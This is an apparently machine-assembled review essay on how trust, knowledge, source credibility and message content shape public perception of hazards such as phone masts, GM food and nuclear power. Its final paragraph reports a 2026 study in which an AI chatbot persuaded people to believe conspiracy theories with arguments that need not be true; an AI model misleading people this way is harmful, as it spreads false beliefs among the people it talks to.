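Someone can learn a lot about a hazard, such as nuclear weapons, without gaining any influence over it. Pauer and colleagues therefore considered another explanation, drawn from compensatory control theory, which holds that people who lack control over their lives recover a sense of order by depending on someone powerful. On this view, people look to the authorities when they cannot manage a hazard themselves, whether or not they understand it.

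The survey asked participants how much control they felt they had over each hazard, from much less than they would like (1) to much more (7), with 4 as the right amount. Bicycles scored highest, at 4.09, and nuclear weapons lowest, at 1.79. Trust was linked more strongly to lower perceived risk when people felt they had less control (a coefficient of −0.13) than when they felt they had more (−0.10). The gap was wider for hazards people encountered often (−0.27 versus −0.20), but control made no difference to the link for hazards they rarely encountered.

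Three of the same researchers, Pauer, Bastiaan Rutjens and Frenk van Harreveld, had already found signs of this in *Trust is good, control is better* (2024), which reports three surveys of 1,938 people in total about the coronavirus pandemic, the climate crisis and the suffering of farmed animals. The effect of trust on how threatening people found these problems depended on how much personal control they felt, even after the researchers accounted for perceived knowledge and political orientation. Among people who lacked control, trust in the government indirectly reduced their own efforts against the threat and their support for policies to manage it.

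The idea is plausible, and it fits the mast better than the knowledge hypothesis does, because even the engineer cannot turn the mast off. But the evidence is thin. The gap between −0.13 and −0.10 is as small as the gap for knowledge, so if one is too small to matter, the other may be too. The papers also differ on the kind of trust involved. In the three surveys, only the belief that government bodies meant well had the effect, whereas the analysis of 33 hazards found it using confidence in the authorities' competence. Siegrist argues that it is important to ask which form of trust people rely on in a given situation, and that question remains open here.

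Pauer and colleagues treat their result on control as exploratory because their advance plan mentioned control only vaguely. They tested several explanations, and each additional test raises the chance that one will succeed by luck. With ten independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The basic result on control (p < 0.001) is unlikely to be due to luck, but the further finding about frequently encountered hazards (p = 0.006) could more easily be.

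In a confirmatory test, researchers would specify the hazards, the kind of trust and the expected effect size beforehand. Ideally, they would also vary control at random, for example by giving some villagers a vote on where the mast goes. Without this randomization, it is hard to tell whether a lack of control makes people depend on the authorities or people who already distrust the authorities and fear the mast come to want more control.

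### Other tests of the idea

Some studies have supported the original hypothesis. Pauer and colleagues report that K. E. See found the expected pattern in three studies published in 2009, on student loans and environmental pollution. See measured support for a policy and found that people with less knowledge relied more on whether the decision seemed fair and less on its predicted results. This is close to the TCC model's idea that people who cannot judge performance judge something else. The studies leave open whether people's trust also changed how dangerous they thought the pollution was.

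Sailer and colleagues have the best evidence from the COVID-19 pandemic, partly because they tested people's knowledge. In March 2020 they gave 1,182 American adults 16 multiple-choice questions about the coronavirus and asked about their trust in doctors and their plans to follow the official guidelines. People who knew little still planned to comply if they trusted doctors, and the link between knowledge and compliance weakened as trust rose. Trust seemed to make up for missing knowledge, although it prompted caution instead of easing worry. They found no such interaction between trust and knowledge for hoarding and other panic behaviour.

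Other results were mixed or negative. Pauer and colleagues list mixed evidence on social distancing and no significant interaction in a study of how people judged governments' performance. Pauer, Rutjens and van Harreveld also looked for the interaction with knowledge in their surveys on the pandemic, meat consumption and climate change, but did not find it. Most of these studies covered one hazard each and measured different outcomes, so they provide little evidence on the original comparison across hazards.

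The pandemic also showed that the effect of trust depends on whom people trust. *Who is (not) complying with the U. S. social distancing directive* found that Americans who had more trust in their state governors did more social distancing, while those who had more trust in President Trump did less, even after controlling for political orientation. Uninformed people may well look for someone to follow, but that alone doesn't let an observer predict what they will do.

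Trust may also be a source of knowledge rather than a substitute for it. According to *Association Between Public Knowledge About COVID-19, Trust in Information Sources, and Adherence*, people who trusted the CDC and FDA knew more about the virus. Each additional correct answer was associated with 24% higher odds of following all the distancing advice, and knowledge accounted for part of the link between trust and compliance. Almost everything the public knew about the virus in 2020 came from other people, so those who distrusted the agencies may have learned less from them.

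Ignorance can also increase trust. Shepherd and Kay gave 48 students either a simple or a technical description of two obscure forms of fusion power. Those given the technical description rated their understanding at 3.28 out of nine, compared with 5.24 for the others. Shepherd and Kay expected the students who understood less to trust the government more to manage the technology, although something harder to understand should, if anything, be harder to manage. Across five studies, they found support for the idea that feeling ignorant makes people feel dependent on the government, which increases their trust in it and leads them to avoid information that might disturb that trust. This idea concerns how much people trust, while Siegrist and Cvetkovich's hypothesis concerns how closely trust is tied to perceived risk. An obscure technology could raise everyone's trust without changing the correlation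 between trust and perceived risk.

### New technologies

The largest collection of evidence on new technologies is *Factors Influencing Public Risk Perception of Emerging Technologies* (2023), a meta-analysis that pooled 449 correlations from 272 papers on genetic modification, nanotechnology, artificial intelligence, and information and communication technology. The average correlation with perceived risk was −0.302 for trust and −0.128 for knowledge. Squaring these correlations shows that trust accounts for about 9% of the variation in perceived risk and knowledge for less than 2%.

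Trust is clearly the better predictor, but this does not show that it replaces knowledge. An average correlation of −0.3 could come from −0.6 among people who know little about a technology and zero among those who know a lot, or from −0.3 in both groups. The meta-analysis did not separate the two groups. It found that the type of technology made no significant difference to the correlations. If unfamiliarity made trust more important, one might expect a stronger correlation for nanotechnology than for mobile phones, but the researchers grouped studies by technology, not by how much people knew about it.

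Correlations between trust and perceived risk ranged from −0.801 to 0.176 across individual studies. For these extremes, the meta-analysis cites a study of mobile payment and another of mobile shopping in Cameroon. Chance cannot explain this range, because the average sample was about 430 people, and a true correlation of −0.3 would usually come out between about −0.38 and −0.22 in a sample of that size. Culture accounts for a little of the variation. The link was stronger in countries where people are less accepting of unequal power (−0.390, compared with −0.287 elsewhere) and in more individualistic countries (−0.365, compared with −0.289).

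Much of the rest may come from what the studies measured. Trusting a payment app largely means expecting it not to lose one's money, and perceived risk means expecting that it might, so questions about trust and risk can easily measure the same belief twice and produce a correlation near −0.8. Trust in a government to regulate modified crops is more distinct from the perceived risk of eating them. This explanation is a guess, because the meta-analysis did not test whether the wording of the questions affected the correlations. Trust in a source that warns of a hazard could raise perceived risk and produce a positive correlation, but that seems an unlikely explanation for results about a shopping app.

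The relationship between knowledge and perceived risk was just as inconsistent, with correlations from −0.528 to 0.345. This is reasonable, because learning more should make people worry about smoking but mostly not about microwave ovens. Among Pauer and colleagues' participants, those who felt better informed saw slightly more risk.

People who know little about a technology probably do rely on those they trust, because they have little other basis for judging it. The evidence that they stop doing so once they know more is much weaker. Teaching the village about radio waves would probably not make a phone company's reputation irrelevant, because residents who had learned a good deal would still want to know who was going to run the mast.

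## Does trust lead people to accept a risk, or does acceptance lead them to trust?

A villager who distrusts the phone company and opposes its mast could have reached those opinions in either order. She may have distrusted the company first, perhaps after an argument over a bill, and concluded that its mast would be unsafe. Or she may have disliked the mast from the start and decided that anyone who wanted to build one must be dishonest. Researchers could not tell the two cases apart from a survey. The order matters to the company because earning her trust should change her mind about the mast in the first case but would probably achieve little in the second.

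### The two accounts

Eiser, Miles and Frewer (2002), in *Trust, perceived risk and attitudes toward food technologies*, called the view that trust leads to acceptance the causal chain account. Terwel (2009), in *Origins and consequences of public trust*, explains that in this account trust in the organisations responsible for a technology changes how much risk and benefit people see in it, and these judgements determine whether they accept it. Siegrist had proposed a model of this kind for gene technology in 2000. In the pure form of the account, trust affects acceptance only through perceived risk and benefit, so a rise in trust would not change acceptance unless it changed at least one of them.

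In the associationist view, people start with a general attitude to the hazard, and their answers about risk, benefit and trust all express it. Trust and perceived risk are correlated on this view because both reflect that attitude, not because one causes the other.

This view builds on the American psychologist Paul Slovic's idea of the affect heuristic. Affect is a quick feeling that something is good or bad, and a heuristic is a rule of thumb. According to *GM foods and the misperception of risk perception* (Gaskell, Allum and colleagues, 2004), people's feelings about something come first and shape how risky they think it is, though they usually imagine the reverse. They see less risk in what attracts them and more in what puts them off. Suppose the phone company points out that the mast will let people call an ambulance from anywhere in the valley. That has no bearing on radiation, but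 a villager who now likes the mast more may also judge its radiation to be less dangerous. If the associationist view is right, she may think better of the company as well.

The two accounts seem to imply different patterns in survey answers. Suppose a general feeling about masts correlates at 0.5 with trust in the company and at −0.6 with perceived risk. If that feeling is the only link between trust and perceived risk, the two should correlate at 0.5 × −0.6, or −0.3. They should not correlate at all among villagers who feel the same about masts. In the causal account, some correlation should remain among these villagers.

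Some shrinkage is likely in either case. Suppose researchers measure general feeling by acceptance of the mast, and the causal account is true, with trust and perceived risk correlated at −0.3, perceived risk and acceptance at −0.8, and no other links. Comparing only villagers with the same level of acceptance would still weaken the correlation between trust and perceived risk from −0.30 to about −0.19, even though trust caused all of it. Asking villagers directly about their feelings doesn't solve the problem either, because a villager's distrust of the company may have caused her bad feeling about the mast.

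### British surveys on modified food

Poortinga and Pidgeon (2005), in *Trust in Risk Regulation*, compared the two accounts using three sets of survey data on British public attitudes to genetically modified (GM) food. They concluded that trust in regulation reflected how acceptable people already found the food, rather than making them more or less accepting of it. People's feelings about GM food accounted for much of the correlation between their answers on risk, benefit, trust and acceptability.

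Three data sets make a fluke less likely, but they don't show whether trust or acceptance came first. Someone who lost faith in the government's food regulators in the 1990s might have come to dislike GM food as a result. Her dislike would then explain her later answers about both trust and risk, so she would seem to fit the associationist view even though her distrust came first.

### The beer and yoghurt experiment

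Frewer and colleagues partly addressed this problem by measuring participants' attitudes before they saw the source they would later rate. Scholderer (2004) describes the experiment in detail in *Consumer Attitudes towards Genetically Modified Foods in Europe*. The experiment followed workshops in which 48 experts on food biotechnology discussed how to communicate with consumers. Most of the experts wanted to provide more information. A smaller number preferred to build trust but could not say exactly how trust would change anyone's mind.

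In the summer of 1999, interviewers stopped shoppers in the four countries and asked them to rate gene technology in food production on three seven-point scales, one of which ran from "extremely bad" to "extremely good". The 1,405 participants then looked at four beers or four yoghurts, one of them genetically modified. The modified beer was cheap and took less energy to brew, and the modified yoghurt was fat-free and smooth without additives.

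About 1,200 participants also received either a four-page brochure with the main arguments of supporters and opponents or a one-page leaflet about the modified product. The experimenters randomly attributed the material to the European Commission or to one of two fictitious groups, a "European Association of Industry" and a "European Association of Consumers". The remaining participants read nothing. Afterwards, everyone rated the risks and benefits of GM food, and those who had read something also rated the expertise and trustworthiness of its source.

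Attitudes barely changed. Scholderer found only that the answers of people who had read something contained about 5% more random error than the answers of those who had not. The interviewers had already turned away shoppers who gave gene technology the lowest possible rating on all three scales, so the failure to persuade was not due to a few firm opponents.

People who were already more favourable to gene technology rated the source as more trustworthy, whichever source it was. They had formed their attitudes to GM food before they saw the leaflet, so trust in the leaflet cannot have caused those attitudes. This is evidence that attitudes influence trust.

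The size of the effect is less clear. Scholderer reports that prior attitudes explained 7% of the variation in ratings of the source's expertise and 10% for trustworthiness, almost twice as much as the identity of the source. But in his results for individual countries, prior attitudes never explained more than 8%, and the average was about 6% for both ratings. Across the four countries and two ratings, prior attitudes explained more than the source in four of the eight cases, the same in two and less in two. Still, 6% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.24, which is close to the usual link between trust and perceived risk. Attitudes could therefore produce much of that link even if trust had no effect on perceived risk.

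The experiment is much weaker evidence that trust has no influence on attitudes. A proper test required some participants to trust their source far more than others did, but the three names made little difference to trust. The source explained at most 5% of the variation in trust ratings in any country. If trust caused a correlation of −0.3 with perceived risk, it would explain 9% of the variation in perceived risk. The source would then explain only 0.05 × 0.09, or less than 0.5%, of the variation in perceived risk, an effect that would be very easy to miss.

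Scholderer also warns that a consumer organisation that promoted GM food might lose its credibility. The experiment doesn't quite show this, because participants rated the sources only after reading the material, and those who read nothing did not rate them at all. We therefore can't tell whether anyone's opinion of a source fell. Opponents of GM food might have given any official-sounding European body a low rating.

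### How much is there for trust to explain?

Some critics think this argument about cause and effect gives trust too much attention. Sjöberg (2001), in *Limits of Knowledge and the Limited Importance of Trust*, points out that trust and perceived risk correlate at only about 0.3 in absolute value. The two therefore share only about 9% of their variance, whichever causes the other.

Nine per cent is a larger effect than it sounds. If villagers' answers followed a normal distribution, a correlation of this size would put about 60% of the more trusting half of the village in the less worried half, compared with 50% if trust and worry were unrelated. That difference would matter to a company facing a close vote. But about 40% of the more trusting villagers would still be among the more worried, and trust does little to explain their worry.

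Sjöberg's explanation is that people doubt how much anyone knows. A villager can believe that the health agency is honest and competent, and still think that science has not discovered everything that radio waves do to the body. In his studies, members of the public and politicians believed that technology had many unknown effects, and this belief predicted perceived risk better than trust did. Experts on nuclear waste seemed to think that little remained unknown in their own field. If he is right, an agency can prove its honesty without addressing what worries many people. An associationist could reply that people say there must be unknown effects because they already dislike the technology, and Sjöberg's surveys can't rule that out.

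Gaskell and colleagues asked whether risk was the main issue. In group discussions in ten European countries, people questioned the point of modifying food when the shops were full and the food was already good. The researchers then analysed a 1999 survey of 17 European countries, grouping 4,524 respondents by whether they thought GM food would benefit many people and whether they thought it posed risks to future generations.

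| Group | Sees benefits | Sees risks | Share of sample | Would encourage GM food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade-off | Yes | Yes | 18% | 52% |
| Relaxed | Yes | No | 14% | 81% |
| Sceptical | No | Yes | 62% | 17% |
| Uninterested | No | No | 6% | 27% |

The last row is the most important, although the group is small. Only about a quarter of these people, who saw no risk in GM food, wanted to encourage it, compared with about half of the trade-off group, who did see risks. Gaskell and colleagues note a similar case with mobile phones, which people kept buying despite frequent reports that they might damage the brain.

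The researchers also propose that people who see no benefit stop thinking about the matter, so their view of the risk hardly affects their support. On the researchers' measure of support, the gap between those who saw the least and the most risk was about 0.7 among people who strongly agreed that there were benefits, and about 0.3 among those who saw none. But accounting for this difference raised the share of variation explained by their model only from 27.0% to 27.3%, so it isn't strong evidence that the groups reason differently.

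People who trusted the government, industry and shops more were more likely to see benefits and less likely to see risks. Both the causal account and the associationist view would predict this. Gaskell and colleagues suggest that the sceptics' rejection may itself come from the affect heuristic, as when a villager calls a mast useless because he dislikes it.

### Experiments that changed trust

Researchers can test the causal account more directly by making people trust an organisation and seeing whether their view of the hazard changes. Terwel reports two such experiments, with 73 and 75 students at Leiden University. Both experiments concerned carbon capture and storage, which means trapping carbon dioxide and keeping it underground, for example in empty gas fields.

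The students read about "Organization A", which the experimenters said was real but had to remain anonymous. In the first experiment, they learned either that it had a lot of knowledge and experience of carbon dioxide or that it had little. In the second, they learned that it was honest and open or that it was dishonest and often misleading. They also learned whether it supported or opposed carbon storage. Everyone read about the same two risks and two benefits. Average acceptance of the technology, on a seven-point scale, came out as follows:

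| Description of the organisation | It supports carbon storage | It opposes carbon storage |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledgeable | 4.71 | 3.28 |
| Less knowledgeable | 4.25 | 4.60 |
| Honest | 4.78 | 4.11 |
| Dishonest | 3.59 | 4.72 |

Students followed the knowledgeable organisation and went against the dishonest one. The differences in the other two rows were not statistically significant. The descriptions accounted for 58% of the variation in trust in the first experiment and 48% in the second, far more than the names on the GM leaflets had.

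The experiments gave less support to the rest of the causal chain. In the first, the knowledgeable organisation's position changed both perceived risk and perceived benefit, but only perceived benefit was related to acceptance. In the second, neither perception explained why students reacted against the dishonest organisation. The results were more consistent with students first rejecting the technology and then lowering their view of its benefits to match. Terwel therefore suggests that the causal account may be right for trust in competence, and something like the associationist view for trust in honesty.

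The evidence for this possible solution comes from only two small experiments. The students answered the questions about risk, benefit and acceptance in one sitting, so the order of those judgements is as uncertain as it would be in a survey. The experiments do show that a description of an organisation can change how people feel about the technology it supports or opposes.

Liu, Bouman and colleagues (2020) found the same in *Effects of competence- and integrity-based trust on public acceptability of renewable energy*. They asked 252 people in China and 188 in the Netherlands to imagine that an energy company was planning a wind farm near their homes. The company was either honest or dishonest, and either experienced or inexperienced. Honesty made the wind farm more acceptable in both countries, but it accounted for 23% of the variation in acceptability in China and only 3% in the Netherlands.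 Experience helped only in China, and only when the company was dishonest.

Liu and colleagues did not ask participants about risks and benefits, so their experiment did not test whether perceptions of these link trust to acceptance. They also described the honest company as having taken great account of residents' interests in the past. Participants may have expected such a company to build a better wind farm, in which case the description told them about the project as well as giving them a reason to trust the company.

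Participants in these experiments judged an unnamed organisation or an imaginary project, whereas the shoppers in 1999 judged a technology that Europeans had argued about for years. Perhaps trust helps people form an attitude to something unfamiliar, and once that attitude has settled, it determines whom they trust. This would reconcile most of the results, but none of the experiments compared a new hazard with an old one.

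### Before and after Fukushima

Siegrist and Visschers (2013), in *Acceptance of nuclear power*, surveyed people in German-speaking Switzerland in autumn 2010, a few months before the 2011 Fukushima accident. They surveyed them again immediately after the accident and in October 2011, and 463 people answered all three times. Acceptance of nuclear power fell after the accident, and the drop lasted. *Risk Perception of Nuclear Energy After Fukushima* (2018) reports that Swiss opinion became only slightly more positive between 2012 and 2014.

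Vivianne Visschers and Siegrist also analysed trust before and after the accident. According to *Risk Perception of Nuclear Energy After Fukushima*, they found that trust strongly affected perceived risks and benefits at both times, and influenced acceptance through them. The causal account predicts this pattern, which evidently persisted even after a severe accident.

Trust reported in 2010 can't have been a reaction to an accident in 2011. But it could easily have resulted from liking nuclear power in 2010, and people who liked it then probably still liked it more than their neighbours did after the accident. To support the view that trust affects perceived risk, the surveys would have to show that among people who saw the same risk before the accident, those with less trust became more worried after it. Strong links between trust and perceived risk at two different times do not establish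 that.

One result, from *Trust is good, control is better*, counts against a purely associationist view. In its surveys, the link between trust and perceived threat still depended on personal control after the researchers adjusted for the affect heuristic. If trust merely expressed a general feeling, the adjustment should have removed that dependence. However, the measure of feeling may have been imperfect, and each survey questioned people only once.

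Siegrist, who has done as much as anyone to develop the causal account, treats the question as open in his review. He calls for more experiments on whether trust influences attitudes or results from them, and asks what makes people rely on one rule of thumb instead of another. His view that the importance of trust varies is compatible with both accounts, but it also makes the causal account harder to refute, because a supporter can say that any study with a negative result examined the wrong hazard or the wrong kind of trust.

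Most surveys published since then have assumed a direction in advance. *Social acceptance of genetic engineering technology* put trust first and found that it was linked to acceptance only through perceived benefit and risk, with benefit having the largest effect. *An investigation of perceived risk dimensions in acceptability of shared autonomous vehicles* treated trust as a result of perceived risk, while noting that researchers still disagree about the order. *Understanding public trust in information about interim nuclear waste storage* used acceptance of a storage site to predict trust in what the authorities said about it. The same correlation is consistent with either direction, so these results do not show which survey assumed the right one. *Ethical concerns toward medical artificial intelligence and acceptance intentions*, a 2026 survey, more cautiously describes its links between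 risk, trust and acceptance only as associations.

### What would settle it

One approach is to survey the same people at least three times and compare each person with herself. *Owners of a conspiratorial heart?*, a study of loneliness and conspiracy beliefs, explains that the usual analysis of repeated surveys can mislead because it assumes everybody fluctuates around the same average, when some people are always more trusting or more anxious than others. A better model gives each person her own average. Researchers could then test whether a villager who trusts the company less than she usually does becomes more worried than usual by the next survey, or whether the worry comes first.

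Comparing different people can give a very different answer from tracking the same people over time. *Longitudinal analysis shows possible distinct patterns of associations between conspiracy beliefs* found a correlation of −0.79 between people's trust in institutions and their belief in conspiracy theories, but little sign that a change in one led to a later change in the other within the same person. The same might be true of trust and perceived risk.

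Even this method could give the wrong answer if a newspaper story damaged trust at once and raised worry a few weeks later. An experiment would avoid this problem by changing trust and the general feeling about the hazard separately. In the village, researchers could tell a random half of the residents that the phone company had been caught overcharging its customers, which is relevant to its honesty but not to radiation. Independently, they could tell a random half about the ambulance calls, which make the mast more attractive but are unrelated to the company's character.

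If the story about overcharging made people think the radiation was more dangerous, trust would be influencing perceived risk. If the news about ambulances made them think the company was more honest, their feelings about the mast would be influencing trust. Both could easily happen, so the researchers would need to compare the sizes of the effects. They would also need to check that the overcharging story had changed people's trust in the company and that the ambulance news had changed their feelings about the mast, and to repeat the experiment in a village that had been fighting over a mast for years.

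## When experiments vary the source and the content separately, which matters more?

An experimenter can test the messenger claim without settling whether trust or acceptance comes first, because chance decides which household gets which leaflet.

Suppose a researcher runs a small version of the leaflet experiment, with two signatures and two texts, and asks each household to rate the danger from the mast between 0 and 10. In this invented example, the average ratings are:

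| Signature | Reassuring text | Text on open questions |
|---|---|---|
| Health agency | 3.0 | 4.4 |
| Phone company | 4.0 | 5.0 |

The agency's leaflets average 3.7 and the company's 4.5, so the signature makes a difference of 0.8. The reassuring text averages 3.5 and the other text 4.7, a difference of 1.2, so content matters more here. The signature also makes a bigger difference with the reassuring text (1.0) than with the other text (0.6).

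Now suppose the company has just paid a fine for falsifying its measurements, and its two leaflets average 6.5 and 6.9 instead. The effect of the signature rises to 3.0, while the effect of the text falls to 0.9. The source now matters much more than the content, but only because the researcher chose a less trustworthy company.

No single experiment can show whether the source or the content matters more in general, because differences between sources and differences between texts cannot be measured in the same unit. Researchers can reduce this problem by testing many of the messengers and messages that people actually meet. They can also keep the sources and texts the same and vary something else, such as how much the audience has at stake. If the relative size of the two effects then changes, the choice of sources and texts cannot be the reason.

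### Oppenheimer and *Pravda*

The best-known early experiment used sources that were about as far apart in trustworthiness as possible. In *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, Hovland and Weiss (1951) gave history students at Yale four articles on topical questions, such as whether anyone could yet build a practicable atomic submarine. Each article had two versions with opposite conclusions, and either version could carry the name of a trusted or a distrusted source. The submarine article named either Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the laboratory that built the atomic bomb, or *Pravda*, the Soviet Communist Party's newspaper. About 94% of the students rated Oppenheimer as trustworthy, and about 1% rated *Pravda* as trustworthy.

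The students gave their opinions five days before reading and again straight after. Hovland and Weiss counted how often opinions moved towards the article's conclusion and subtracted the cases where they moved away. The net change was 23.0% for trusted sources and 6.6% for distrusted ones. On the submarine, it was 36% for Oppenheimer and zero for *Pravda*. But on whether television would close cinemas, the figure was slightly higher for a film-gossip columnist than for *Fortune* magazine (16.7% against 12.9%), although far fewer students trusted her. Perhaps they thought a gossip columnist would know about cinemas.

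Four weeks later the trusted sources had lost their advantage. Their figure had fallen to about 12%, and the figure for distrusted sources had risen to about 14%. Hovland and Weiss thought the students had stopped connecting what they had read with who had written it. A student who has just read *Pravda* knows its argument but rejects it, whereas a month later he may remember the argument without thinking of *Pravda*. Psychologists call the delayed gain for distrusted sources the sleeper effect.

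The gain for distrusted sources is less certain than the loss for trusted ones. The statistical test compared the two changes with each other, and critics found the same in later experiments. Those experiments typically showed that the gap between sources closed, mainly because of the loss for the trusted source, but they did not show a significant gain for the distrusted source by itself.

Even so, if the gap closes in a month, a respected signature may not keep a village calm for the life of a mast. Hovland and Weiss expected an exception when people cannot think about an issue without thinking of the source. The phone company could easily be such a case, since villagers will remember whose mast it is whenever they look at it.

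Hovland and Weiss found that the source can matter a great deal when the text stays the same, but they did not test whether it matters more than the text. They never compared good arguments with bad ones, and both versions of each article used much the same facts.

Wilson and Sherrell (1993), in *Source effects in communication and persuasion research*, pooled the results of earlier experiments and found that the choice of source explained an average of 9% of the variation in persuasion. The figure was 16% when experimenters compared an expert with a non-expert. These averages come only from studies with statistically significant findings, so they are probably too high.

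Pornpitakpan (2004) reviewed five decades of evidence in *The Persuasiveness of Source Credibility* and concluded that the more credible source is usually more persuasive. However, some experiments found that credibility could make a source less persuasive, depending on factors such as the message and the audience.

### Two routes to persuasion

A theory from the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo may explain why the results vary. In their theory, people change their minds either by thinking through the arguments, which is the central route, or by relying instead on a cue such as the speaker's expertise or charm, which is the peripheral route. People take the central route when they are both motivated and able to judge the arguments, so the messenger should matter most to people who don't care much about the arguments or can't follow them.

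Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, tested the part about motivation. They played 145 students at the University of Missouri a recording in favour of requiring final-year students to pass a comprehensive exam to graduate. They told half the students that the exam might start the following year, when it would affect them, and the other half that it might start in ten years.

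The students also learned that the recording was based on a report by either the Carnegie Commission on Higher Education, led by a Princeton professor, or a class at a local high school. The strong version offered statistics, for example that such exams had reversed a fall in test scores at other universities. The weak version relied on opinions and anecdotes, including one about a friend of the author who had taken such an exam and now had a prestigious academic job.

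The table gives the students' average attitudes to the exam as standardised scores, where higher scores mean more support. Students who heard no recording averaged −0.18.

| Exam would start | Source | Strong arguments | Weak arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next year | Carnegie Commission | 0.64 | −0.38 |
| Next year | High school class | 0.61 | −0.58 |
| In ten years | Carnegie Commission | 0.40 | 0.25 |
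| In ten years | High school class | −0.12 | −0.64 |

Among students who might have to take the exam, better arguments raised support by an average of 1.1 and the better source raised it by 0.1. Among the other students, better arguments raised it by 0.3 and the better source by 0.7.

The arguments differed much more in quality than the sources did in qualifications. Students rated the strong arguments at 8.9 out of 11 and the weak ones at 4.5, but rated the two sources' qualifications at 6.8 and 5.7. We can therefore conclude little from the ratio of 1.1 to 0.1. The reversal is more informative, because both groups heard the same recordings and the same descriptions of the source. However, each of the eight combinations had only about 18 students, and the shift in the effect of the source was barely significant.

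The arguments also affected what students thought of the source. Those who heard the strong arguments rated the speaker's qualifications at 7.6, compared with 4.9 for those who heard the weak ones. This gap was larger than the gap in ratings between a Princeton professor's commission and a high school class. Credibility therefore depends partly on the message, so a phone company with a poor reputation might improve it a little with a good leaflet.

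Chaiken (1980) had already tested likability against the number of arguments. People with little at stake were more persuaded by one argument from a likable speaker than by five from an unlikable one. People with more at stake leaned slightly the other way. One problem with this sort of test, Petty and colleagues pointed out, is that people can notice that a speech contains many arguments without thinking about any of them.

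Stiff, in *Cognitive Processing of Persuasive Message Cues*, did not accept that people choose between the two routes, and preferred an account based on Daniel Kahneman's idea that mental capacity is elastic. If that is right, people who care about an issue may give more attention to everything, including who is speaking. A later meta-analysis found a narrower pattern than the two-route theory implies. A lack of motivation or ability made the source more important only among people who had no attitude beforehand and could not form one from the message. The source's influence on them then faded quickly.

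The theory gives no simple prediction for hazards. A mother whose child attends the school beside the mast has good reason to examine the leaflet, but she may be unable to judge a claim about radio waves. She is likely to use the arguments she can assess, such as whether the company considered another site, and to rely on the source for the physics. Someone answering a national survey about masts in general has much less reason to make the effort. Surveys and student experiments may therefore exaggerate how much the messenger matters to people who live near a hazard. Petty and colleagues made a similar complaint that researchers in their own field had long used topics that hardly concerned the audience, which may explain many of the studies that emphasise the source.

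### Party leaders against arguments

Voters can form an opinion without knowing anything about a policy by relying on elite cues, which are signals from party leaders or other prominent figures about what people on their own side think. Bullock (2011), in *Elite Influence on Public Opinion in an Informed Electorate*, ran two experiments to see whether such cues crowd out information about the policy itself. He found that people rarely know even a little about policies, but when they do, the information seems to affect their attitudes at least as much as the party cues, even though politics seems a likely place for the messenger to matter more.

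This suggests that party cues have strong effects in surveys partly because most respondents have no other information to use, which is similar to the shortcut claim about trust.

Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023), in *Partisans’ receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*, tested whether party loyalty stops people from considering the other side's arguments. They used 48 messages containing arguments and evidence on 24 policy issues, and told some participants that their own party's leader, Donald Trump or Joe Biden, opposed the message's position.

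In experiments by Tappin and colleagues, a party leader's position often changed attitudes more than the message did, but it did not make the message less effective. Suppose an argument raises a Republican's support for a policy by 5 points on a 100-point scale, and Trump's opposition lowers it by 8. If loyalty made her ignore the argument, hearing both would lower her support by 8 points. Their results correspond to a fall of 3, because the argument keeps its full effect. In *Have we become too partisan to be swayed*, Rand says people treated the leader's position and the argument as separate pieces of evidence and combined them.

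The study used so many issues and messages that its result is unlikely to depend on one unusually good argument. Brailey and Kelly repeated the analysis in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)* and found that the main results held up under further checks. But participants learned only what their leader thought, without the reasons partisan media would normally supply, so the cues were probably weaker than the ones people encounter in real life.

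Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus (2013) were less hopeful in *How Elite Partisan Polarization Affects Public Opinion Formation*, finding that when the parties are polarised, endorsements influence opinion more and substantive information influences it less, while people become more confident in the opinions they form. It is not obvious how to reconcile this with the later experiment. Learning that one's leader disagrees may have a different effect from learning that the two parties are far apart, since people who learn the latter also learn that the issue is part of the fight between the parties.

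### Scientists, journalists and new technology

Most of these experiments were not about hazards. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) came closer in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, which asked 2,142 Americans about the environmental effects of AI. A control group read nothing. The others read either that AI saves energy or that it consumes as much as whole nations, in a text from either a scientist or a journalist. Participants then rated AI's likely effect on the environment from −100 to 100.

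The control group's average rating was 8.5. The favourable text raised the average above that by 20.4 points when it came from a scientist and 20.7 when it came from a journalist. The unfavourable text lowered it by 28.4 points when it came from a scientist and 30.4 when it came from a journalist. Reversing the message therefore changed the average rating by about 50 points, while changing the messenger changed it by at most 2.

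Content mattered far more than the messenger here, but the comparison favored content. The texts said opposite things, while the journalist was reporting what scientists had found and so borrowed some of their authority. An oil company and an environmental group might have produced a much larger gap. An honest communicator also cannot choose between opposite accounts of the evidence, so a fairer comparison is between the messenger's 2 points and the 20 to 30 that came from reading either text instead of nothing. The effect of content is still much larger on that comparison.

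The effects were smaller for policy than for beliefs. The unfavourable text raised support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies by only about 5 points on the same kind of scale. The messenger made a significant difference to only one outcome, whether people would prefer a refrigerator with AI. With so many outcomes tested, one such result could easily be due to chance.

An American experiment on nuclear power with about 1,600 participants shows how easily source and content can get mixed together. Democrats and Republicans guessed what share of scientists, of their own party or of the other party wanted to expand nuclear energy, then saw the real figure and guessed again. Learning that 65% of scientists did raised people's estimates. Learning the figure for their own party tended to lower them, and the researchers suggested that party cues might have backfired.

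But each group also saw a different number. In polls at the time, about 60% of Republicans and 39% of Democrats favoured nuclear power. A Democrat who guessed that half her party was in favour, and then read 39%, would lower her estimate whatever she thought of her party. A test of the source alone would have given every group the same percentage.

The experimenters also tried calling the technology "atomic" instead of "nuclear". This didn't change attitudes to it, but people who read "atomic" trusted scientists slightly less (5.12 against 5.43 on the researchers' scale). Perhaps they took the unfamiliar word as an attempt to disguise something.

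### Chatbots as messengers

Chatbots provide a newer test, because few people have a long history of trusting or distrusting them. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that conversations with an AI chatbot durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, cite follow-up work in which such conversations succeeded even when people thought they were talking to a human, and a 2026 study in which the technology persuaded people to believe conspiracy theories. The chatbot's arguments seem to have mattered more than whether people thought it was a human or a machine, and the arguments did not have to be true to persuade them.

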